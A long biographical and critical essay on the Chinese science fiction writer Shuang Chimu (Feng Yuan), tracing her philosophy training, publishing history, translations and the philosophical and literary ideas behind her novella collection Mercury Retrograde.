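# Shuang Chimu (双翅目): Philosophy Training and Career in Chinese Science Fiction

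## Who is Shuang Chimu, and what is her academic background?

Shuang Chimu (双翅目) is the pen name of Feng Yuan, a Chinese science fiction writer born in 1987. The name is the Chinese word for Diptera, the order of insects that includes flies, gnats and mosquitoes, and literally means "two-wing order". She writes mainly short stories and novellas. In *当我们以科幻的“新奇”理解世界*, an interview with 李 (2025) for the newspaper Qingdao Daily, she said she had published four collections in ten years, the latest being *Mercury Retrograde* (《水星逆行》). She is also a trained philosopher who specializes in aesthetics, the branch of philosophy concerned with art, beauty and sensory experience.

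### The magazine and the two prizes

Many Chinese science fiction writers were first published in Science Fiction World (科幻世界), a magazine that started in 1979 in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province. It also publishes books.

It became so important because the genre had few other secure outlets. According to the SF Encyclopedia, after the People's Republic was founded in 1949, translators brought in many Soviet works, along with the Soviet idea of science fiction as a way to popularize science. 吕 and 方 (2025), in *1991—2006 年《科幻世界》科幻文学生产机制发展流变研究*, describe a few years around 1980 when science fiction sold well and the literary establishment accepted it. By the mid-1980s it had become marginal. Critics were arguing over what kind of writing it was, and a new policy required periodicals to cover their own costs.

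Science Fiction World survived by becoming more commercial. According to 吕 and 方, the magazine reorganised itself for the market between 1991 and 2006, brought on successive cohorts of professional writers, and then moved into books, where it found commercial success. The writers of those years are known as the New Generation (新生代). Shuang Chimu turned nineteen in 2006, so she belongs to a later cohort that grew up with an established science fiction market.

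The magazine set up the Galaxy Awards (银河奖), China's oldest science fiction prize, in 1985. The Xingyun Awards (华语科幻星云奖) date from 2010 and honour science fiction written in Chinese. *Xingyun* means "nebula", so English-language pages such as NYU Shanghai's *Award-Winning Author Regina Wang Probes the Future of China's Sci-Fi* use the name "Chinese Nebula Award". The prize is unrelated to the American Nebula Awards.

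The Xingyun rules define a novella (中篇) as a work of 25,000 to just under 80,000 Chinese characters, and *Mercury Retrograde* consists of five novellas. 刘 (2023), in *2022 年度中国中篇科幻小说创作综述*, surveyed the form using the awards' reference list of candidates and counted about 70 science fiction novellas for 2022, somewhat fewer than in either of the two previous years. The reference list included 53 of them, of which only 17 (32.1%) were first published on paper. The others first appeared online, on the WeChat accounts of science fiction companies, in competitions or on commercial reading platforms, though 刘 adds that the good ones usually reach print later. So by the time Shuang Chimu was writing the novellas in her fourth book, the magazine that had carried the genre through the 1990s was one of many outlets.

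### From science fiction to philosophy

Shuang Chimu told 李 that her interest in philosophy came largely from her love of science fiction, and that she went on to major in philosophy at university. As an undergraduate she read *Solaris*, her first book by Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist and philosopher who remains her favourite science fiction writer. In the novel, scientists spend generations failing to understand an ocean that seems to think. She still finds it hard to imagine anyone surpassing the book on its subject.

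She describes her degree using an idea from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that a science changes by replacing one whole framework, or paradigm, with another. She says that modern philosophy, the Chinese and Western traditions, the history of ideas, and the histories of religion and society each required her to learn a new framework on its own terms. She compares this to learning the rules of a science fiction novel's invented world.

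She does not name her university in the interview. The places and dates come from a staff profile, Nankai University's *Feng Yuan*, which mentions neither the pen name nor any fiction. The profile almost certainly describes the same person, but this is an inference. The name alone proves little, because the profile gives it only in Latin letters, and many Chinese names look alike when written that way. However, the school, field and years also match. In August 2019, the literary scholar Mingwei Song introduced a speaker at a convention in Dublin as Feng Yuan, a doctoral student in philosophy and aesthetics at Renmin University of China, also known as Shuang Chimu for her science fiction. The Feng Yuan who teaches at Nankai took a doctorate in aesthetics at Renmin between 2015 and 2021, was in London for much of 2019, and has published an article on science fiction.

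Shuang Chimu entered the School of Philosophy at Renmin University in Beijing in September 2006, spent January to August 2009 as an exchange student at the University of Copenhagen, and took her bachelor's degree in July 2010. In September 2011 she moved to the Netherlands for a research master's at Radboud University in Nijmegen, which she completed in February 2014. She specialised in metaphysics and epistemology, the branches of philosophy that deal with what exists and how we can know it.

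She came to aesthetics fairly late, returning to Renmin in September 2015 for the doctorate and finishing it in June 2021. If July 2025 was in her tenth year of writing under the pen name, she began using it around the time she started the doctorate, and was both a doctoral student and a science fiction writer for nearly six years. From February to August 2019 she was also a full-time associate research student in cultural studies at Goldsmiths, University of London, in its Department of Media, Communications and Cultural Studies.

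Her academic papers follow the same path from metaphysics to art. The earliest paper Nankai University lists is "The Divergence between Badiou and Heidegger", which she and Niu Hongbao published in the journal *Jiangxi Social Science* in 2014, soon after she finished her master's in metaphysics. The two philosophers disagree about how to study being, the most general subject in philosophy. Alain Badiou leaves it to mathematics, while Martin Heidegger turned to language and poetry.

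In 2018 she published another paper with Niu, in *Art Magazine*, on how representation and form meet in the image. She published two more papers in 2019. One, written with Yang Xinhua, discusses the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's reading of the painter Francis Bacon. Deleuze held that Bacon's distorted figures act directly on the viewer's senses rather than illustrating a story. The paper's English title, "To Harness the Sensible of Insensible", points to the same question of how a painting can make someone feel what cannot be seen. She wrote the other, "Dimensions of Contemporary Image Interpretations", alone. It appeared first in *Designs* and then in *Art Theories*, a journal from Renmin's Information Center for Social Sciences.

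She also translated two chapters, about 127 printed pages, of *Aesthetics: A Reader in Philosophy of the Arts*, a textbook edited by David Goldblatt and Lee B. Brown. China Renmin University Press published the Chinese edition in 2016.

### Dublin, 2019

Judging by their titles, none of the works up to this point are about science fiction. She gave a reason at the 77th World Science Fiction Convention in Dublin, on an academic-track panel called "Global Perspectives on Chinese Science Fiction". Song, who chaired the panel, asked the speakers what Chinese science fiction is when one looks beyond the People's Republic to the wider Chinese-speaking world. Song also asked how the genre, once marginal at home, had changed now that it had readers around the world.

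The background to the second question was the success of Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Yan Feng, a literary scholar at Fudan University, told the audience that it had sold more than 1.5 million copies in English. The other speakers came from literature, translation and publishing. The novelist Chen Qiufan thought Liu's success was an exception and wondered whether China had enough good writers to follow it. The translator Emily Xueni Jin talked about English-language editors who ask for changes because a story sounds weird to them.

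Feng Yuan spoke last, and briefly, from the perspective of philosophy. She said that people usually think of her department as conservative, but that it was paying more and more attention to how to understand technology today. New theories about how people perceive science and technology seemed relevant to her to how Chinese scholars and readers receive Chinese science fiction.

When she first planned her doctoral thesis, she could find no proper place in it for Chinese science fiction because she feared the examiners would not be able to review such material appropriately. Two years later, she felt she could add at least two chapters on it. She explained that academics in several fields had begun to study the genre, so more scholars now knew it. This is one student's impression of one department, but it is fairly concrete evidence of how quickly the subject's standing was changing. Nankai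 University lists her degree and its dates but not her thesis title, so it is unclear whether she wrote the chapters.

Her other point was about pictures, by then her academic subject. At a panel the day before, on art from all cultures, she had shown the cover of an old issue of Science Fiction World. It intrigued most of the audience, and people wanted to know where to find more art that combined technology with Chinese culture. On the spot, she could think of only two examples, cyberpunk and silkpunk. Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction about computer networks and urban decay, and it often uses stock images of Asian cities. Silkpunk is the American writer Ken Liu's name for stories whose machines draw on East Asian materials and traditions. Neither label began in mainland China, which tends to support her conclusion that Chinese science fiction, including its art, still had a long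 way to go before foreign readers would be aware of it.

### Nankai

She joined Nankai University in Tianjin in July 2021, the month after she finished her doctorate, and is a lecturer in its College of Philosophy. Her research areas are aesthetics, continental philosophy (the mainly French and German tradition that includes Heidegger, Badiou and Deleuze), iconology (the study of what images mean) and media studies. She teaches an undergraduate course on the image and Western aesthetics, and graduate courses on aesthetic theory, selected readings in Western aesthetics, and Immanuel Kant's aesthetics.

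"Science Fiction: A Modern History of Imaginative Perspectives" is the first paper on the list about science fiction. She is the sole author of the ten-page piece, which appeared the same year in the sixth issue of *Flower City* for 2021. *Flower City* is a literary magazine, so the paper went to readers of fiction more than to philosophers. It is the most recent publication on her profile, where the heading for monographs is empty. The profile lists only selected publications and has probably not been updated since 2021, so it is poor evidence that she has stopped publishing academic work.

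The two kinds of writing interfere with each other, or perhaps help each other. 李 reminded her that she had said she wrote several of the pieces in *Mercury Retrograde* to let off steam when she was stuck on an academic paper. By her own dating, she wrote most of the book in 2021 and 2022, during the last months of her doctorate and her first year and a half at Nankai.

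## How did she begin publishing, and what books, prizes and translations followed?

Shuang Chimu's earliest story with a known date is "Echo Wall" (回音壁), from 2015, around the time she began using the pen name. She told 李 that her decade of publishing ran from *The Rooster Prince* (《公鸡王子》) to *Mercury Retrograde*.

The Echo Wall is the round wall at the Temple of Heaven in Beijing, famous for carrying a whisper from one side to the other. Its Chinese name is now also the word for a soundbar, the long loudspeaker that sits under a television. That is probably why the story sometimes appears in English as "Music Bar".

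### Getting into print

It is unclear which magazine, website or competition first accepted her work, but two candidates started too late to have published "Echo Wall" in 2015. One is the Chinese edition of the American magazine *Galaxy's Edge* (银河边缘). Its publisher, Eight Light Minutes, opened in Chengdu in 2016, according to the industry directory in Vector's *Chinese SF* (2021), a special issue of the British Science Fiction Association's journal. The other is Future Affairs Administration, a company that dates from the same year and has since published more than 300 new authors.

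Shuang Chimu may have started publishing through one of the routes open to newcomers that year, but this is unconfirmed. A new writer could still send a story to Science Fiction World or enter a competition. The competitions included the Master of Future Award, which had been aimed at new writers since 2012, and the Morning Star Award, a prize for beginners set up by a foundation that started in March 2015. Another route was Douban Read, the e-book platform of the social network Douban. Peng Simeng, a writer three years younger than Shuang Chimu, won its competition with a 2016 novella.

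She told 李 that at first she wrote mostly by intuition, because she had science fiction ideas and wanted to get them down. Over the decade her interest moved from ideas towards language, form and narrative structure, though she said she had never quite given up "idea literature" (点子文学).

### The four collections

In the interview, she names only the first and last of her four collections. The first is *The Rooster Prince*. Collections often take their title from one of their stories, so when she dates her decade from *The Rooster Prince*, she may mean either a story from about 2015 or the book named after it. The book may have come out somewhat later.

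*The Lynx School* (《猞猁学派》), from January 2020, is probably one of the two collections in between, since it falls within the right years and contains one of her stories. But it is sometimes called an anthology, which in English usually means a book by several writers. If it is one, she would not have counted it among her own four. The title of the other collection is unconfirmed.

*Mercury Retrograde* is the only one of the four with full details available. Yilin Press published its five novellas in January 2025. It entered a crowded market. 科技日报 (2024), the Chinese science and technology newspaper, reported that China had published an average of 660 science fiction books a year over the previous five years.

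### Stories from 2019 and 2020

Three more stories have dates, and all three titles echo older works.

"My Family and Other Evolving Animals" (我的家人和其他进化中的动物们), which Author Wars' *My Family and Other Evolving Animals* dates to 2019, adds one word to the title of Gerald Durrell's *My Family and Other Animals*, a memoir about his childhood as a young naturalist on Corfu, his odd relatives and the island's wildlife.

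The story in *The Lynx School* is 盆儿鬼与提箱人, roughly "The Pot Ghost and the Suitcase Carrier". The pot ghost comes from a Yuan dynasty (1271–1368) play in which a potter murders a traveller, burns the body and works the remains into a clay pot. The ghost then complains until the case reaches Judge Bao, the incorruptible magistrate of Chinese legend.

The third, also from 2020, is "Guerrillas of Unauthorised Births" (超生游击队). Chinese readers of her age would immediately recognise the title from a comic sketch in the 1990 Spring Festival gala, the television variety show that much of the country watches on the eve of the lunar new year. In the sketch, a couple keep moving so they can have more children than the family-planning rules allow. *Chaosheng* (超生) was the ordinary word for having a child over the permitted number. The English title "Superbionic Guerilla", also in circulation, is a mistranslation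 that loses the joke.

These three titles suggest that she had been borrowing from older works, both highbrow and popular, for some years before *Mercury Retrograde*, so the rewritten stage classics in that book seem less of a new departure. Titles alone, however, are weak evidence of how the stories use their sources.

### Praise and prizes

The clearest early sign of Shuang Chimu's standing comes from a history of women in Chinese science fiction that Regina Kanyu Wang wrote for Vector. Wang, a writer who also worked for Storycom, a Shanghai company that places Chinese science fiction abroad, included her in a short list of further names to know and described her as "highly praised by many SF fans in China".

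It is unclear whether Shuang Chimu has ever won or been a finalist for a Galaxy or Xingyun Award. In the same list, Wang introduced Congyun "Mu Ming" Gu as a winner of all the major Chinese science fiction awards, and Zhou Wen as the first woman to win the Terran Prize, which George R. R. Martin set up. Wang mentioned Shuang Chimu's doctorate and fans, but no prize. 李 did not mention one either when introducing her to newspaper readers four years later. Wang would probably have mentioned a major win before 2021, so the omission is some evidence against one. It is much weaker evidence against a shortlisting or a minor award, which a one-line introduction could easily leave out.

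Prizes have a large influence on what people write in China, perhaps more than elsewhere. 刘 noticed that most of the science fiction novellas of 2022, in print and online, were competition entries, and concluded that prizes were setting the direction of the form. Some prizes also set the subject. The Lenghu Award, named after an abandoned oil town in northwest China with a Mars-like landscape, requires every entry to mention the town. 刘 found that some authors did so only as a formality, with no effect on the story.

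刘 does not discuss Shuang Chimu, although she was writing most of *Mercury Retrograde* at about that time. The omission is little evidence of her reputation, because 刘 covered only a selection of the year's novellas and admitted that good ones would be missing. A novella written in 2022 also may not have come out that year. Shuang Chimu did not describe any of the five as a competition piece. She told 李 that they took up themes she wanted to explore further before turning to novels.

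### German, then English

Her work appeared in German before it appeared in English. "The Pot Ghost and the Suitcase Carrier" came out in September 2020 in the German anthology *Quantenträume* ("Quantum Dreams"), eight months after *The Lynx School* was published in China. That is quick for a translation, so the translator may well have worked from a manuscript or an earlier printing.

An English translation followed in July 2022, when Clarkesworld Books published "My Family and Other Evolving Animals" in *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction*. The editors were Wang, the writer and scholar Xia Jia, and Neil Clarke, who runs the American magazine *Clarkesworld*. Wang had already recommended Shuang Chimu in *Vector*, so the selection was not a wholly independent endorsement, though the other two editors had to agree.

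The book was meant to introduce eight writers whom English readers did not yet know. SciFi Mind's *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction*, a review of the anthology, says that none of the eight had appeared in English before. The publisher's description on Apple Books' *New Voices in Chinese Science Fiction* says only that they had not appeared in English "at that time", which seems to mean when the editors chose them. "My Family and Other Evolving Animals" is thus very probably her first story in English, though another could have appeared between the selection and the book's publication.

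The eight writers were "new" mainly to the readers. The SciFi Mind reviewer pointed out that most were already well established in China, where Shuang Chimu had been publishing for seven years. The reviewer singled out five stories as especially impressive, including one about villagers who leap onto a gigantic moving bridge and another about a scientist who trains a mechanical hand to match a master bamboo weaver, but did not discuss Shuang Chimu's story.

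Both translations are single stories in anthologies, then the usual way for Chinese science fiction writers without a novel to sell to reach readers abroad. In a talk at the 2019 Dublin convention, printed in *Vector*, Wang described how Storycom had approached *Clarkesworld* in 2015 with a plan to translate Chinese stories. Clarke hesitated because he had never heard of the company, but then agreed. More than forty stories and novellas had since come out in English, and magazines in other countries had begun to ask for the same arrangement. By then Storycom was also working with German, Italian and Spanish publishers.

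Wang acknowledged that book publishers mostly want novels and that short fiction gets far less attention from publishers, translators and readers. Shuang Chimu had built her career on short fiction, so the turn to novels she announced in 2025 could change her prospects abroad as well as her writing.

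## What does philosophy do in her fiction?

Shuang Chimu told 李 that the overlap between philosophy and science fiction is the hidden foundation of her writing. She sometimes borrows a philosophical framework to think about a story's structure and themes. Nearly everything on record about how she does this comes from that one interview, which is better evidence of her intentions than of whether she achieved them.

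### From frameworks to stories

She starts from her experience of studying philosophy as one Kuhnian paradigm after another. Even familiar words can change meaning from one paradigm to the next. A student who goes from Aristotle to David Hume, for example, has to relearn the word "cause", because Aristotle counted a thing's purpose among its causes, while Hume meant little more by the word than one kind of event regularly following another.

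She compares this kind of relearning to entering an invented world, though the example is not hers. So she sometimes thinks of philosophy as world-building that stays close to reality, and she considers this the most essential similarity between the two.

A philosopher has to give reasons for thinking that the world really is as a theory describes it, whereas a novelist mainly has to keep the world consistent. Shuang Chimu uses that freedom to explore questions that traditional philosophers never reached, or never approached in a particular way. She says that fiction can try out ideas that a paper cannot argue for. A story can assume a premise without defending it against objections, and follow the people who have to live with it.

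Philosophers also do this in thought experiments, so the distinction is less sharp than she suggests. But a thought experiment usually leaves out everything except the point at issue. Shuang Chimu instead packs many things into her novellas, and she has a theory that supports this approach.

### Newton, Leibniz and the baroque

"Baroque" normally refers to the ornate European art and music of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, but Shuang Chimu uses it more broadly. She told 李 that some scholars treat the baroque and the classical as two basic ways of understanding the world. Classical thinking is stable and linear, while baroque thinking is complex and full of tension. She did not name the scholars, but one may be Deleuze, whose reading of Francis Bacon she had written about and who published *The Fold*, a book on Leibniz and the baroque, in 1988.

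Her own example is the disagreement between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Newton thought that space and time are absolute. In his view, space is a fixed container that would still exist if every object vanished, and time passes at the same rate whatever happens. Leibniz thought that space is only the order in which things exist side by side, and time the order in which they follow one another, so there would be no space or time without things.

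Leibniz defended this view in letters to Newton's ally Samuel Clarke in 1715 and 1716. Suppose God had put the whole universe a little further east. If Newton was right, that would be a different arrangement, yet nobody could detect the difference and God would have no reason to prefer either position. Leibniz concluded that there was no difference, and so no container. Newton had a good argument too. The surface of water in a spinning bucket curves even when the water isn't moving relative to the bucket, so Newton thought the water must be turning relative to space itself.

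Shuang Chimu connects the dispute to calculus, the mathematics of change, which both men invented at nearly the same time. She says that modern calculus is closer to Leibniz's version in its notation and logic, and that Leibniz built his version on the same idea of relations.

This is partly right. Newton wrote ẏ for the rate at which a quantity *y* flows, and pictured all quantities as flowing in time. Leibniz's dy/dx compares a tiny change in one quantity with a tiny change in another, and neither quantity has to be time. But someone can use his notation and reject his view of space. Leonhard Euler, who did as much as anyone to develop Leibniz's calculus, defended absolute space.

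Her version of the history is too neat, then, but it helps explain what she wants from a story. If Leibniz was right, there is no neutral background, and a thing's location depends on everything around it. A baroque story would presumably work the same way, with each scene taking its meaning more from the other scenes and older texts around it than from its place in a single sequence of events.

She also thinks that the natural sciences have, in a sense, already become baroque and that literature has not kept up. She blames mainstream publishing and readers' habits, which push writers towards simpler, more direct and more functional language. She may well be right about the market, but it does not follow that writers should resist this pressure, because complicated physics does not by itself require complicated prose.

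### Lem and what cannot be known

Shuang Chimu considers Lem unequalled among novelists in thought, structure and precision of language. In *Solaris*, a psychologist named Kelvin arrives at a station above the thinking ocean and meets his dead wife, whom the ocean has recreated from his mind. In *人造宇宙的忧惧*, the critic 殷罗毕 treats this reunion as the core of the story. Shuang Chimu instead admires how Lem deals with the scale of the cosmos and the question of human existence together, without losing literary quality or philosophical depth.

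李 asked her whether the unsolved mystery in *Solaris* had inspired the title novella of *Mercury Retrograde*, and whether she was an agnostic or a mystic. The second question fits the title. Mercury is in retrograde when its motion relative to the Earth makes it appear to move backwards across the sky. Astrologers blame these periods for mishaps, and the Chinese abbreviation, 水逆, is everyday slang for a run of bad luck.

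She did not say whether *Solaris* influenced the novella. On the other question, she called herself a "partial agnostic" but not a mystic. She thinks people can explain the world, though never completely. They can observe and generalise about many of its mechanisms, but can perhaps only acknowledge that some ultimate questions exist.

She illustrates this with Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), in which scientists on a secret American project try to decode what may be a message from space and never establish what it means. Towards the end, scholars put forward one grand theory of the universe after another, and the theories partly agree and partly contradict each other. To Shuang Chimu, this shows that the universe allows many explanations while its final nature stays unknown. She finds nothing mystical in this variety of theories.

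Having several incompatible theories does not prove that nobody will ever find the right one, since there may not be enough evidence yet. But her view suits a writer who learned philosophy as a series of frameworks, because it lets her take each theory seriously as a world with its own rules without choosing between them.

### The teahouse at the end of the universe

She used these ideas in the five novellas in *Mercury Retrograde*. When she saw the stories together, they seemed weightier than she had expected and made her think harder about how the scientific and literary sides of science fiction fit together.

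One of the boldest is 太阳系片场：宇宙尽头的茶馆, roughly "Solar System Film Set: The Teahouse at the End of the Universe". The title recalls Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, but the teahouse comes from Lao She's *Teahouse* (《茶馆》, 1957), one of the best-known plays in modern Chinese theatre. Its three acts follow dozens of characters through the same Beijing teahouse in 1898, in the warlord years after the fall of the empire, and after the war with Japan. The manager keeps changing the business to suit the times, but he loses it and takes his own life.

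Shuang Chimu moves all this to a quantum film set at the edge of the universe, where the manager is reborn again and again. He goes through history once in the play, but it seems he has to keep repeating it in the story.

Critics have called the method "folded narrative" (折叠叙事). Shuang Chimu accepted the term and described three layers. She began by folding Lao She's text directly into the science fiction setting, keeping its narrative frame, the feel of its language and the logic of its characters. She then folded his reflections on his own era into her generation's experience of social structures and changing times. Finally, she folded the strange, futuristic language of science fiction into the play's period atmosphere and colloquial speech.

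She wanted readers to feel a tension between the strange and the familiar, and she admitted that this was a risk. She said that readers who love literature, or who know Lao She's work well, tend to rate the story very highly, while others feel distant from it. This is to be expected, since a reader who has never met the manager before will find nothing familiar in the story.

李 wondered whether the story implied that realist classics must now go through a "science fiction collapse" to reach modern readers. Shuang Chimu disagreed. She thinks a true classic can speak to any period without such help, and that the themes of *Teahouse*, such as a crowd of people trapped in the same predicament, are very hard to rewrite.

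She worries about readers. Far fewer people have read the classics than she had imagined, and she thinks deep reading is disappearing in a media environment driven by speed, algorithms and consumption. She is not sure literature will ever regain its former heights. If she is right about readers, stories like this one will have fewer and fewer suitable ones.

A second story in the "Solar System Film Set" series reworks Anton Chekhov's *The Seagull*, first performed in 1896. Shuang Chimu said that both plays belong to the turn towards modern society, when a break in history throws people and institutions into crisis. By moving them to the end of the universe, she wanted to show that such crises go beyond one nation or period, and even beyond humanity.

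*The Seagull* suits this treatment because it already contains a little science fiction. In the first act, a young writer who wants new artistic forms stages a play about the Earth 200,000 years from now, when every living creature is dead and only a world soul remains. His mother mocks it. Shuang Chimu did not mention this scene to 李, so it is unclear whether it influenced her choice.

The series is also an experiment in form. Many novels now read like scripts, driven by dialogue and quick scenes, so she did the reverse and turned scripts into prose fiction. In doing so, she learned how the two forms differ in construction, pace, density of language and the movement of characters.

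### A writing brush and a language problem

Another novella in the book, 毛颖兔与柏木大学的图书资料室 (roughly "The Mao Ying Rabbit and the Library Reference Room of Cypress University"), draws on a mock biography by the Tang dynasty writer Han Yu (768–824). Han Yu tells the life of Mao Ying, a writing brush made of rabbit hair, in the solemn style of an official history. The brush serves the First Emperor as a secretary until it grows old and bald and the emperor stops sending for it. Some of Han Yu's contemporaries thought the piece ridiculous, and his friend Liu Zongyuan wrote a defence of it. The classic Shuang Chimu chose was therefore a stylistic experiment in its own time. At the end of her story, the brush travels upstream towards the "ancient future" of the underground stacks.

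She named this novella and the teahouse story as her main attempts to address a problem she thinks is peculiar to science fiction in Chinese. Most of the genre's technical vocabulary consists of translated Western terms, which often sound like translations and lack continuity with the rest of the language. She wants to bring this vocabulary together with Chinese's very long literary tradition, which has its own rhetoric and sense of beauty. In the teahouse story, for example, a word like 量子 ("quantum") has no roots in the Beijing speech of Lao She's characters.

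*Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, Huang's 2024 doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh, describes how Ken Liu meets the same gap in the opposite direction when he translates Chinese science fiction into English. He finds the scientific terms easy because English is the global language of science, but words from Chinese culture and history are harder. He sometimes translates an idiom literally so that English readers can enjoy its strangeness. In Shuang Chimu's Chinese, by contrast, the scientific language sounds foreign.

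Her precedent for a solution is also a translator, Zhu Shenghao, who translated most of Shakespeare's plays before his death in 1944 and whose Chinese version is her favourite. She regards Shakespeare as strongly baroque because of his repetition, exaggeration, paradox and complicated sound patterns. For some of the poetic passages, she says, Zhu drew on the style of the *Songs of Chu* (楚辞), an ancient collection of verse from southern China that is rich in repetition, elaborate description and layered imagery. She concludes that Chinese has already had a baroque, and that writers could explore one again through either that old style or new structures with several voices.

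Zhu's success is encouraging, but he was translating poetry into poetry. It does not show that the same style can absorb quantum physics.

### Difficulty and escape

According to 李, most readers at first find that *Mercury Retrograde* resembles an academic paper without notes. Shuang Chimu accepts that the book is hard to get into, partly, she says, because she changes style and narrative method from one story to the next. She defends these changes as aesthetically necessary in pursuing her own idea of the avant-garde. She insists that science fiction does not have to be popular or sacrifice literary quality.

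This answers only part of the complaint. Some of the difficulty comes from complicated prose, and the baroque is a reason to write that way. But a paper without notes is hard because its author assumes knowledge that the reader may not have. The divided response to the teahouse story suggests that this assumed knowledge causes at least half the difficulty, and a theory of style doesn't help readers who haven't seen the play.

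She was more critical of the book's interest in the past. She has mixed feelings about tradition. She said she was looking for classical ways of thinking that fit modern and postmodern thought, and had no wish to revive the past or be nostalgic for it. She agrees with Lem that ancient and mystical ideas can be beautiful but are often useless against contemporary problems.

She acknowledged that the book falls short of that standard. She had deliberately avoided describing some present difficulties, partly because of the book's themes and partly because of when she wrote it. In 2021 and 2022 she had no way to address in fiction what she called the structural crises of the moment, so looking back was partly an escape from reality. She did not say which crises she meant.

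### How scholars place her

In *New Wonders of a Nonbinary Universe*, Song includes Shuang Chimu among nine women and nonbinary writers, born between 1983 and 1992, who Song argues imagine a "nonbinary posthuman universe". "Posthuman" here means that humans are no longer clearly separate from machines and other species, or more important than them. "Nonbinary" refers to gender and, more broadly, to a break with thinking in pairs of opposites. Song even rereads Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* in this way. Throughout the argument, Song uses the images of a "Möbius" space-time with no beginning or end and the chimera, a monster that combines self and other.

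Parts of this fit her well. A manager who is repeatedly reborn and a brush on its way to an ancient future both belong in a time without a clear beginning or end. She also likes theories that conflict and partly agree, which suits someone who distrusts simple opposites. But her whole account of style rests on a pair of opposites, the baroque and the classical.

Song also sees Chinese science fiction as a break with realism, but Shuang Chimu builds on a realist play and wants to write more directly about the present. Song's abstract is about a generation and covers none of her stories, so the label is only a starting point for reading them.

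Huang offers a sharper test, although the thesis's bibliography lists nothing by Shuang Chimu. Huang criticises "Chinese-style science fiction", in which writers use traditional culture as the novum, the strange new element that makes a science fiction world different from ours. Huang argues that this reduces Chinese culture to a timeless essence and leaves Western science fiction as the norm.

Editors can encourage this. Huang quotes Yu Chen, who co-edited the anthology *The Way Spring Arrives* with Regina Kanyu Wang, as saying that they gave up some wonderful stories clearly influenced by Hollywood and chose more that retell myths and legends.

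Most of what Shuang Chimu says suggests that her fiction is not a case of this. She treats Lao She and Chekhov alike, finds the baroque in Shakespeare as well as in the *Songs of Chu*, and rejects nostalgia. Still, the novella about Han Yu's brush looks like an example at first, and 李 listed the rewritten classics and the forgotten past among the novel things in Shuang Chimu's work.

She also traces Chinese science fiction theory to the May Fourth movement of 1919, whose supporters demanded science and democracy and attacked much of tradition. She said science fiction should not retell old stories with new technology if that means keeping their violence, class attitudes or prejudice about sex and race. Huang's criticism applies better to what she says about language, where she does contrast a rich Chinese tradition with an imported Western science. That contrast is too simple, because translated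 words become ordinary Chinese with use.

### Towards novels

In July 2025 Shuang Chimu described the five novellas as preparation for longer work. She said that if her next stage is to respond to reality, she will have to deal with the divisions and distortions of today's world in both the story and the writing itself, and that this will not be easy. She gave no title, subject or date for a novel, and it is unclear whether she has published any new fiction since.
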